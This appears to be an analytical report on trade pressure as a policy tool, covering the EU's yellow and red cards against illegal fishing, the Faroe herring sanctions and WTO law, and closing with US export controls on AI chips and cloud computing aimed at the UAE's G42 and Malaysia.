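The authors also predict that wild-catch fishing and processing would shrink by at least 30% if a ban lasted two or three years. The EU bought only about 12% of Vietnam's wild-caught exports, so the industry would probably shrink that much only if other customers bought less too. The authors thought the United States or Japan might follow the EU's example, and VASEP has warned that the effects could spread to other markets. Sales to both countries grew under the yellow card, so a warning alone did not have this effect, but a red card might.

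### Adding the American and Japanese markets

A country would find it harder to avoid a ban if the other big importers joined in. Sumaila, a fisheries economist, built an index of how exposed each exporting country would be to a red card. It adds three ratios:

- the share of the country's fish exports that goes to the EU, counted once;
- fish sales to the EU as a share of all the country's exports, counted twice;
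- fish sales to the EU as a share of its GDP, counted three times.

A country's score can range from zero to six. Seychelles has the highest, about 2.8, based on ratios of 0.877, 0.584 and 0.241. The weights reflect Sumaila's own judgement that a country is more vulnerable if fish sales to Europe make up a large part of its whole economy.

Most of the 20 countries and territories with the highest scores are small, and none is among the ten largest suppliers to the EU, the United States and Japan. Fifteen of the EU's 20 largest suppliers also sold large amounts to the United States or Japan, so they could probably redirect some of their fish. Sumaila concludes that EU cards can put strong pressure on certain countries but do little by themselves to reduce illegal fishing worldwide.

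A joint ban by the EU and the other two markets would have threatened about four times as much Thai trade as an EU ban alone. Between 2010 and 2014, Thailand sold about $1.05 billion of fish a year to the EU and $4.42 billion a year to all three markets together.

The index is less reliable than this simple comparison. Sumaila reports that a joint system would double the number of top 50 exporters among the 20 most exposed countries from 11 to 22, which is impossible for a list of 20. The published list for the joint system includes only ten of these exporters. The EU-only scores also leave out any ratio for which a country is not in the top 20. Iceland, for example, gets no points for the share of its fish exports that goes to the EU. The index also measures how much trade is exposed, not how much a country would lose after looking for new buyers.

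It also omits the rule that stops EU vessels from fishing in a listed country's waters under private deals. Sumaila points out that this rule might lead a member state with a large distant-water fleet, such as Spain, to oppose a red card.

The United States and Japan now also have import rules against illegal fishing. Together with the EU, they buy 58% of the world's seafood imports, according to Itad's *Beyond the catch* (2025). But the US Seafood Import Monitoring Program traces particular products and does not give countries cards, so these rules fall short of the joint system Sumaila had in mind.

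The American programme has still reduced trade. In *Assessing the Impact of Seafood Import Monitoring Program (SIMP)*, Kim and He (a different Kim from the co-author of the study on EU cards) used US import data from 2015 to 2023. The programme covered some products earlier than others, which let them compare products already under the rules with those that weren't. They found that the rules reduced the value and quantity of imports and raised the price per unit, and these effects grew over time. Some countries stopped selling certain products to the United States.

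The staggered start makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison before and after a card. The evidence supports the idea that paperwork and checks can reduce trade without a ban. The effects were also larger for exporters over which the United States had more market power, as expected under the market-access view. But higher prices hurt American buyers, and Kim and He measured trade, not whether foreign governments reformed.

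### How large a threat governments responded to

The best test of whether lost sales mattered is to compare carded countries that could sell fish to the EU with those that couldn't. Of the 20 countries and territories the Commission had warned by October 2015, 13 had permission to export seafood to the EU at some point from 2005 to 2016. The EU eventually lifted the cards of all 13, but it lifted the cards of only three of the other seven (Togo, Tuvalu and Vanuatu).

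This strongly supports the market-access view. It also helps explain why Belize and Guinea got off the EU's list and Cambodia didn't, since Cambodia had no fish sales to Europe to recover.

Permission to export may partly reflect a country's ability to reform, though, because a country that can meet the EU's certificate and hygiene rules may also find it easier to reform its fisheries. Togo, Tuvalu and Vanuatu also satisfied the Commission without any fish sales to the EU to protect. Some governments may have hoped to start exporting. Of the cards issued since 2016, only Kiribati's has been lifted, and Kiribati joined the list of countries approved under EU health rules while its card was in force.

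Among countries that exported to the EU, larger sales don't seem to have produced faster results. Belize sold only about €7 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of its GDP by Sumaila's figures, and it came off the list 13 months after its red card. Sales were a similar share of GDP in Vietnam and twice that share in Ecuador, yet both still had yellow cards in November 2025. Ghana depends on European buyers far more than Thailand does, but by then Ghana's second card had been in force for over four years.

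There is little evidence on how governments respond to the largest threats, because the EU has rarely made them. Of the 20 countries and territories most exposed on Sumaila's EU-only list, only Ghana and Senegal have received a card.

A threat to a few percent of seafood exports was often enough to get a government's attention, perhaps because the losses would fall on a few companies. A cannery that sells mainly to Europe could go out of business even if the country's total exports barely changed, so its owners have good reason to lobby ministers. But the likely loss of European sales was too small to explain Thailand's reforms by itself. American pressure and Thailand's concern about its reputation must account for much of the rest.

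## The standard demanded and the treaties joined

The EU's cards seem to have brought countries into at least one major fishing treaty. When the Commission first warned them, eleven states had not joined the UN agreement on fish stocks that cross boundaries, and nine have since joined. Few other countries joined in the same years. But joining rarely settled a case, because the Commission mostly judged what governments did about illegal fishing. It used its own reading of international law, parts of which legal scholars dispute. Critics also ask why the Commission has never warned China.

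### Treaties joined after a warning

Thailand joined three agreements while its yellow card was in force. In May 2016 it joined the Port State Measures Agreement, whose members can refuse port entry or services to foreign vessels suspected of illegal fishing. In April 2017 it joined the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, the 1995 treaty on stocks that cross boundaries. That year it also joined the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement, a regional body, according to Environmental Justice Foundation, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF. Naiki and Rakpong point out that the Commission had given Thailand's failure to ratify the Fish Stocks Agreement as one reason for the warning, so the card probably influenced the decision to join it.

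Eight other states joined the Fish Stocks Agreement after a first warning. The dates below are from the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* and ECOLEX's *Agreement on Port State Measures*, which runs to August 2020.

| Country | First yellow card | Joined Fish Stocks Agreement | Joined Port State Measures Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
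| Philippines | June 2014 | September 2014 | April 2018 |
| Ghana | November 2013 | January 2017 | November 2016 |
| Thailand | April 2015 | April 2017 | May 2016 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | December 2014 | February 2018 | December 2015 |
| Vanuatu | November 2012 | March 2018 | May 2016 |
| Vietnam | October 2017 | December 2018 | January 2019 |
| Cambodia | November 2012 | March 2020 | December 2019 |
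| Togo | November 2012 | May 2022 | December 2016 |
| Comoros | October 2015 | May 2025 | After August 2020 |

The Commission has warned 26 states, not counting Taiwan and Curaçao. Fourteen of them belonged to the Fish Stocks Agreement before the first cards in November 2012. By September 2025, all but Cameroon and Sierra Leone had joined, bringing the number to 24. Among the roughly 105 other non-EU coastal states, membership rose only from 39 to 42 over the same period, with Chile, Benin and Saudi Arabia joining.

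That difference is too large to be due to chance. The IUU Regulation tells the Commission to consider whether a country has ratified this agreement, so a government that wanted its card lifted had a reason to join. But carded countries may also have more at stake in fishing than the average coastal state, which would explain why more of them had joined before 2012. Some of the nine might therefore have joined without a card.

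Fear of losing European sales can't explain most of these decisions. Five of the nine countries (Cambodia, Comoros, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Togo and Vanuatu) had no permission to export seafood to the EU at any time from 2005 to 2016. Togo and Vanuatu also joined years after the Commission had lifted their cards. Ratifying a treaty costs a government much less than patrolling its waters, so some of these countries may have joined to look responsible at little expense.

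The evidence is weaker for the Port State Measures Agreement. FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* lists 22 of the 26 carded states, 19 of which joined after their first warning, but it also lists about 60 of the 105 other coastal states. The agreement took effect only in June 2016, and many governments joined around that time whether or not they had a card. China joined in March 2025 without ever receiving a card.

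Joining a treaty was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a card lifted. Belize, Kiribati and Solomon Islands had their cards lifted without joining the Port State Measures Agreement. Vietnam, Cambodia, Comoros, and Saint Kitts and Nevis joined both that agreement and the Fish Stocks Agreement and still had cards in November 2025. Of the 26 states, 15 already belonged to the Fish Stocks Agreement when they received their first warning. The Commission mainly asked governments to control fishing, and treaty membership was one of several other demands.

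#### Regional bodies

Two countries left regional fisheries bodies after their warnings. Belize left the body for tuna in the western and central Pacific in 2015, and those for Indian Ocean tuna and the South Pacific in 2016. Guinea owed the Indian Ocean body more than US$143,000 in 2015 and also left it in 2016. The coalition defends Belize's decision as a way to concentrate limited staff on the two bodies nearest home. That is reasonable for a country whose fleet had shrunk so much, but it reduced participation in the regional bodies rather than increasing it.

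Thailand's record is better evidence that a card can push a country to meet the obligations of a body it has already joined. Thailand had belonged to the Indian Ocean tuna body since 1997, long before the warning. In 2013 that body judged Thailand's compliance with its obligations to be 31% on timeliness and 40% on content. By 2020 the figures were 98% and 92%. Formal measures of treaty participation can mislead, however. In 2018 Guinea got the top score on a UN indicator of how far countries apply agreements against IUU fishing, despite its poor record of reporting to ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna body.

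### The dispute over existing duties

The legal scholar B. Cooreman defends the cards as enforcement of existing duties. But in a 2017 book that Naiki and Rakpong discuss, Cooreman says the EU's demands for legal reform are acceptable only if the country is already legally bound to do what the EU requires.

The Commission's reasons for warning Thailand don't fully meet that condition. For several complaints, including poor logbooks, missing vessel tracking and weak penalties, it cited both the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which binds Thailand, and the FAO's voluntary 2001 plan of action. But for Thailand's unreliable fish-tracing system and its failure to ratify the Fish Stocks Agreement, Naiki and Rakpong list only points in the voluntary plan. Countries have no general duty to ratify treaties, so the EU was asking Thailand to take on a new obligation as well as enforcing existing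 ones.

Thailand didn't contest this reasoning, but a government trying to get a warning lifted has little to gain from a legal argument with the officials who will decide.

#### Cambodia and Article 94

When the Commission gave Cambodia a yellow card in 2012, Cambodia belonged to none of the major binding treaties, including the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Commission therefore relied on customary international law, the rules that bind states because of general practice and acceptance. It treated the convention's articles on high-seas navigation as customary, including Article 94 on a flag state's duty to control its ships. Naiki and Rakpong consider this unproblematic.

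The Commission then went further and said that Article 94 requires a flag state to ensure that its vessels follow the conservation rules of regional fisheries bodies. M. Rosello called this overreach in a 2017 article in Marine Policy. Article 94 requires a flag state to control its ships, but in Rosello's view it does not by itself make them subject to these bodies' fishing limits.

A treaty normally binds only the countries that accept it. If the Commission were right, a state could stay out of a tuna body and still have to obey its catch limits. Many people would welcome this, since outsiders can otherwise take fish that members have agreed to leave in the sea. The convention separately requires states to cooperate in conserving high-seas fish, but that duty is vaguer than a duty to follow another group's quotas, and Rosello's objection to the use of Article 94 seems sound. A. Serdy expressed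 a similar worry in the title of a 2017 article, which calls the IUU concept an "illegitimate short-cut to a legitimate goal".

The Commission had relied on a doubtful reading of one treaty, but Cambodia later accepted much of the obligation by joining another, the Fish Stocks Agreement, in 2020. That agreement expressly requires countries to make their vessels on the high seas comply with regional conservation measures. Even in 2012, the Commission could argue from a widely accepted convention, whereas no agreed standard of that kind yet exists for AI.

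#### Other grounds for the demands

The Commission has also asked countries to regulate what their citizens do on foreign fishing vessels. A. Honniball found a strong correlation between yellow cards, specific EU requests on this subject and later changes in national law, and concluded that the carding procedure had been influential. This suggests that the EU can get fairly technical provisions into other countries' laws.

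J. Scott defends such demands without relying on existing duties. She argues that the EU may be complicit in environmental harm abroad if it could act to prevent it and doesn't. The argument fits this trade well, because a large buyer of illegally caught fish helps pay for illegal fishing. Scott adds that the EU must weigh the harm its measures do in other countries. That would include the harm to Thai boat owners and crews that critics of the cards describe.

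E. R. van der Marel objects that the Commission keeps its recommendations to governments confidential, so nobody outside the talks can check whether it asks the same of every country. Naiki and Rakpong note that a warned country may prefer the secrecy, because the recommendations would reveal how badly it had neglected its duties. That might justify keeping them private during the talks, but it is a weaker reason for withholding them for years after the Commission has lifted a card.

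### The countries without a card

The European Commission's table of decisions contains no card for China, Russia, Japan or Norway. It does contain cards for South Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, which are all among the world's 25 largest producers of wild-caught fish. Japan, Norway and Russia belong to both the Fish Stocks Agreement and the Port State Measures Agreement. Membership doesn't prove that they control their fleets well, but it means that one of the Commission's complaints about Thailand doesn't apply to them.

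China is the hardest case to explain. It catches more fish than any other country, according to FAO's *Boost for the global fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* (2025), and it is still not a party to the Fish Stocks Agreement. Thailand had joined both treaties by April 2017, but the EU did not lift its yellow card for another 21 months.

Critics such as Kadfak and colleagues argue that the scheme spares powerful countries. China could retaliate against European exports in ways that Belize or Togo could not. The Greens in the European Parliament made a similar accusation over South Korea.

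The EU may also have left China alone because the threat would have less effect if China, like most of the EU's largest suppliers, could sell some of its fish elsewhere. A red card would then disrupt the EU's own supply for little result and show other governments that red cards can fail. This is a practical reason, but it wouldn't make the treatment fair.

The Commission can answer that a country without a card may have satisfied it in private. That may well be true of Japan or Norway. It is harder to believe of China and Russia, which were among the five worst performers in the 2023 index of IUU fishing. The table doesn't list reasons why a country has no card, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission was satisfied with these countries or decided not to confront them.

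### Shared stocks and the Faroe Islands

Another EU law, Regulation 1026/2012, covers countries that share a fish stock with the EU. It lets the Commission ban imports and restrict the use of EU ports if such a country fails to cooperate on managing the stock and allows unsustainable fishing. The EU adopted it in 2012, after talks on sharing mackerel in the north-east Atlantic had failed. According to *Linking trade and sustainability* (2025), a presentation by DG MARE, the Commission's fisheries department, the law helped produce a mackerel agreement in 2014. By March 2025 the Commission had used the regulation only once, against the Faroe Islands.

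The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, are outside the EU. In March 2013 their government raised its herring quota by 145% without its neighbours' consent. That gave the islands 17% of the total allowable catch, according to UiT, the Arctic University of Norway. In August the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught from the stocks concerned under Faroese control, and restricted Faroese vessels' access to its ports (European Parliament, 2014). The Faroese government said its quota was lawful and called the sanctions unlawful.

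Denmark took legal action on the Faroe Islands' behalf, although it is an EU member. On 16 August 2013, it responded to the EU's threat of sanctions by starting arbitration under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The EU adopted the sanctions a few days later. In November, Denmark brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In January 2014, the EU blocked the first request for a WTO panel, arguing that the process would take too long, according to Agence Europe's *WTO to decide on EU Faeroe Island herring war*.

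The two sides settled before any ruling. In June 2014 the Faroes agreed to limit their herring catch for the year to 40,000 tonnes. The European Commission's *Herring dispute* (2014) described this as considerably lower than the 2013 limit and no danger to the stock. The sanctions ended on 20 August, a year after they began. But the deal did not settle how much herring the islands were entitled to. SeafoodSource's *EU lifts herring trade ban against Faroes* reported that the Commission said it did not accept 40,000 tonnes as their legitimate share.

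The case is a success for trade pressure, with some reservations. In the Government of the Faroe Islands' *Arbitral and WTO proceedings terminated*, the Faroese prime minister credited the lawsuits, calling them a vital tool for resolving the disagreement. The sanctions, lawsuits and negotiations ran at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The demand was also unusually simple. The Faroese government could satisfy it by changing one number, while Thailand had to build systems for tracking thousands of vessels. The demand was therefore easy to meet and easy for the EU to check, which may be one reason this dispute ended faster than most yellow cards.

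The EU was also a rival in this dispute, because its own fleet fished the same stock. It had an interest in conserving the herring, but every tonne the Faroes gave up could also help EU fishers. The Commission usually has less to gain from the outcome of cases under the IUU Regulation.

In October 2025 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the 2012 regulation. Their text, *amending Regulation (EU) No 1026/2012* (2025), defines "failure to cooperate" as a failure to consult in good faith and make a substantial effort to agree. It gives ten examples, including:

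- refusing to consult all the relevant countries, or breaking off talks without good reason;
- causing undue delays or withholding information;
- ignoring the best available science or past fishing patterns;
- repeatedly insisting on one's own position even when others show flexibility;
- making a partial deal that excludes some of the countries concerned while talks on a full one continue.

A country that adopts the necessary rules but does not enforce them can also face sanctions. The amendment adds some protection for accused countries. If a regional fisheries body covers the stock, the Commission must first raise the matter with that body's compliance committee. The country then has up to 90 days to reply and a reasonable time to correct the problem. Talks must continue after any sanctions begin.

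DG MARE called the proposal technical but said it also sent a political message. The definition makes the rules clearer, which should make them harder to apply arbitrarily. But the Commission still decides whether a country it is negotiating with has been stubborn or slow. Other countries may reasonably ask who would judge the EU by the same ten examples.

### The cards under world trade law

WTO rules generally prohibit import bans. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows exceptions, such as measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, which can include fish. A government that relies on this exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

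The closest precedent is a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such restrictions could fall under the conservation exception, but it ruled against the United States, partly because the US had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a more flexible version. A country can therefore use access to its market to influence conservation abroad, as long as it is flexible and even-handed.

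The cards would probably do well on flexibility, because the Commission visits each country, publishes its reasons, invites a reply and often allows years for reform. Their link with conservation is also fairly strong. In *The EU restrictive trade measures against IUU fishing*, Leroy, Galletti and Chaboud (2016) argue that import demand itself encourages illegal fishing, because illegal catches often sell in the same markets as legal ones.

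Two features of the scheme would be harder to defend. A red card blocks fish from every vessel under the country's flag, including those that obeyed the law. And a red-carded country could ask why the EU treated China differently. If the Commission answered that conditions in China were better, it might have to reveal assessments it now keeps private. The FAO's voluntary plan, on which the Commission relies for some of its complaints, also advises countries to avoid unilateral trade measures.

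No carded country appears to have challenged the IUU Regulation in a WTO dispute, so its legality remains untested. DG MARE, which would have to defend Regulation 1026/2012, says that regulation is compatible with WTO rules if the EU applies it proportionately and without discrimination. The Faroe case ended without a ruling that could confirm or reject this view.

The lack of a challenge doesn't show that governments consider the cards lawful. A yellow card imposes no trade measure that a country could easily contest. A country with a red card could bring a case, but most countries that still have one had little or no fish trade with Europe to recover. Exporters with more at stake, such as Thailand and Vietnam, could expect a faster result from cooperation than from years of litigation.

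### Joint penalties by fisheries bodies

Penalties raise fewer objections of this kind when many countries agree on them. Some countries attract foreign shipowners by staying outside international rules. *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (2005), by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, examines how regional fisheries bodies used market power to get such countries to take part. When members of these bodies limit their catch, an outsider can take more of the fish they leave. Members can reduce that advantage by refusing to buy the outsider's catch.

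ICCAT's bans on bluefin tuna in the 1990s worked roughly in this way. The countries it targeted later became members: Panama in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005. These were clearer cases of recruitment than most of the EU's cards, because the countries joined the body whose members had penalised them. The bans may not be the only reason these countries joined, especially Belize, which became a member almost a decade after ICCAT adopted them.

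ICCAT had two advantages over the EU. Its members included Japan, by far the most important market for bluefin, so countries under a ban had few other places to sell their catch. Its members had also agreed on both the rules and the penalty, which made the demand easier to justify and harder to dismiss as one buyer's preference. But members must agree before they can impose a penalty, and a country with influential friends in the organisation may escape it.

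The joint bans brought Panama and Belize into ICCAT, but membership did not make them responsible flag states. In 2012, after years as members, both were among the first eight countries to get a yellow card, because the EU found that they were failing to control their vessels.

In 2026 the EU used a joint measure against Russia, which has never received a card. Russia had set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes, 22.5% of the total allowable catch. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, a regional body that includes Russia, adopted an EU proposal to cap Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. The limit took effect on 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Other members' vessels may neither refuel Russian boats carrying mackerel above the limit nor take fish from them at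 sea.

The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also decided to apply the restrictions in their own waters and to close their ports to vessels carrying too much mackerel, as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reported. Russian crews can still land their catch at home, so the limit will work only to the extent that they need other countries' ports, fuel and carrier ships.

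## Chip and cloud access used as pressure

The United States controls which foreign buyers get the most advanced AI chips. Since November 2026 it has also restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Emirati AI firm G42 gave up Chinese hardware partly to keep its supply of American chips, and Malaysia began requiring permits to export them. In both cases the United States wanted to keep the technology away from China. Several writers have proposed using the same controls to get countries to join an AI agreement or meet its safety standards, but no government had adopted such a plan by December 2026.

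### What suppliers can withhold

Companies train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips. As of 2025, American firms, above all Nvidia, designed most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of them. Huawei made Chinese alternatives, but they were less powerful and in shorter supply. A country refused new chips can keep using those it has, so the refusal hurts gradually, as those chips age and competitors elsewhere buy better ones. Its government might not feel much pressure for a year or two.

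Chip factories need machines that only a few companies make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and as of 2025 the Dutch government had never let it ship one to China. American and Japanese companies dominate several other steps. Withholding these machines directly threatens only the few countries that want to make advanced chips themselves, but it also makes refusing to sell chips more effective, because it stops new suppliers from appearing.

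Suppliers can also withhold computing power rented over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, and many smaller companies rent out American chips housed in data centres. A provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but it can be hard to know who the customer is because a company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary. For example, Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, as McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

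No government controls chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing by itself, though the United States comes closest. When it withholds access, American companies lose sales, and China has retaliated against earlier controls by restricting mineral exports.

### How a refusal works in law

American export controls work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations, users and purposes. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The exporter applies, so the foreign government has no formal part in the decision. Unlike a government that receives an EU yellow card, it has no right to published reasons or to reply, although it can negotiate with Washington separately.

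The controls still apply after a chip is first sold. A company in Singapore may need an American licence to resell an Nvidia server abroad or to transfer it to another company in Singapore. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to many chips made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment, which lets Washington claim authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

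The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make chips easier or harder to get by changing how it reviews license applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

For most of this period, US export rules did not cover renting chips through the cloud. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore legally rent chips to a customer in a country where shipping those chips would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could use them in a Malaysian data centre.

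### The three tiers of January 2025

The most ambitious attempt to set worldwide terms for access to chips lasted only four months. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
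- Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia, faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none.

The government of a country in the middle group could double its chip cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Data centre operators there could also apply for approval to buy far more chips if they met security conditions. This approval route built on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an October 2024 scheme that approved trusted foreign data centres in advance.

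The tiers were a form of conditional access, because better terms depended partly on what a government agreed to do. But companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then, industry and American allies and partners had protested against it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

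The caps therefore ended too soon to show whether governments would change their policies to get more chips. They did show that such a scheme is hard to maintain. Many countries in the middle group were friendly to the United States and objected to being ranked below others, and American companies objected to losing customers. A new president could also withdraw the whole offer, so any government would have reason to hesitate before making difficult reforms in return.

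### The rules in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally remove most of the tier system until 19 November 2026. The rule that did so also introduced new controls and took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

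The main change concerns remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates 15,824 units, so about 760 would reach the threshold, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model.

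BIS wrote the rule to cover some obvious ways around the limit. If an operator links several sites so that they work as one, the rule counts their combined computing power. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive, that change of use can also require a licence. Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

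The rule still regulates cloud services through the hardware, so renting access to that hardware is still not in itself an export. Lawyers at Wiley Rein say the change substantially narrows the old exemption but does not completely reverse it. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies and their subsidiaries in those countries are largely exempt, provided the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. The host country still gets computing power, but American companies control more of it.

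Earlier in the year, on 31 May, BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need licences for advanced chips wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that unclear rules may have let Chinese firms buy such chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. If American officials disagreed about what their own rules covered, foreign governments are unlikely to have been sure what they had to enforce.

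### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. In 2023 it was buying hardware from Huawei and other Chinese companies while working with American firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI. American officials saw a security risk that G42's Chinese partners might get access to American technology. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to the UAE, which let it directly refuse chips to G42.

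In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware. Fortune (2023) relayed his remark that "we cannot work with both sides." Al-Monitor (2023) reported that G42 was acting to keep its access to American chips, and that Xiao described pressure from the US government and American business partners.

Accounts differ on how much G42 gave up. Al-Monitor described a reduction in Chinese hardware. DIGITIMES reported that, after secret negotiations with the US government, G42 had promised to cut all ties with China in return for continued access to Nvidia chips.

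Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei* reports that White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed Microsoft's role as an alternative to Huawei that June. So the offer included money and a new technology partner as well as the chips.

Other things also pushed G42 in this direction. Fortune (2024) pointed out that G42's announcement came only weeks after the New York Times reported on its Chinese connections. The publicity could have scared off American partners even if BIS had kept granting licences. G42 may also have thought American chips were better. Still, its chief executive named continued access as a reason, and the company acted soon after the licence requirement was introduced. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat mattered,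 but it concerns a change of suppliers, which did not require G42 to persuade a parliament or the UAE to build a new system of regulation.

The rewards grew over the next two years. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security let the UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 buy advanced chips without licences (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). It did this by moving the UAE into a favoured group whose other members are NATO countries and other allies that belong to international export control arrangements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

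G42's break with Huawei was probably not the main reason for this upgrade. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed it to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its help with American military operations, including the strikes on Iran that began in February. Commerce officials also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a crypto company linked to President Trump, and cited concerns that the technology could still reach China.

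Licence-free access weakens Washington's hold over G42, but BIS kept some control. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The United States had earlier asked G42 to change its suppliers. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported that the firm now has to become an American company within nine months, a deadline that would fall at about the time the approvals expire.

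### Malaysia's permits and the new American licences

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and American officials suspect that some of the chips it imports end up in China. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to track shipments of advanced Nvidia chips. In early July Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had drafted a rule to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand.

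Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 14 July by requiring a permit for anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country or moving them through it. Companies also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The response came within days of the report about the draft rule, and the permits addressed Washington's concern.

But Malaysia had another reason to please Washington that month, because the United States had threatened a 25% tariff on its goods from 1 August. A criminal case in Singapore added to the pressure, as prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The threat to chip supplies probably influenced the design of the permits, but the tariff talks make it hard to say how much it mattered by itself.

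Sixteen months after the permits, BIS still put Malaysia on the American list of five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. One reason may be that an export permit only covers chips that leave the country, not chips that a data centre in Johor keeps and rents to a Chinese company.

The government's first response to the November rule was cooperative. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that his ministry was investigating alleged re-exports and would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington formally set out its requirements.

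The Malaysian authorities also knew little about the chips in their country. Johari told parliament that officials lacked proper records of the buyers and had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). If officials still had no such list more than a year after the permit rule, they can't have enforced it very thoroughly. The chipmaker and the exporters know much more about where the chips go, so they would have to share that information for local enforcement to work.

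Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States. But he said it would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

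Anwar was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories, but the American law firms say the November rule controls chips going into Malaysian data centres. He may have been referring to a separate demand in the trade talks, or the two governments may not yet agree on what Malaysia has to do.

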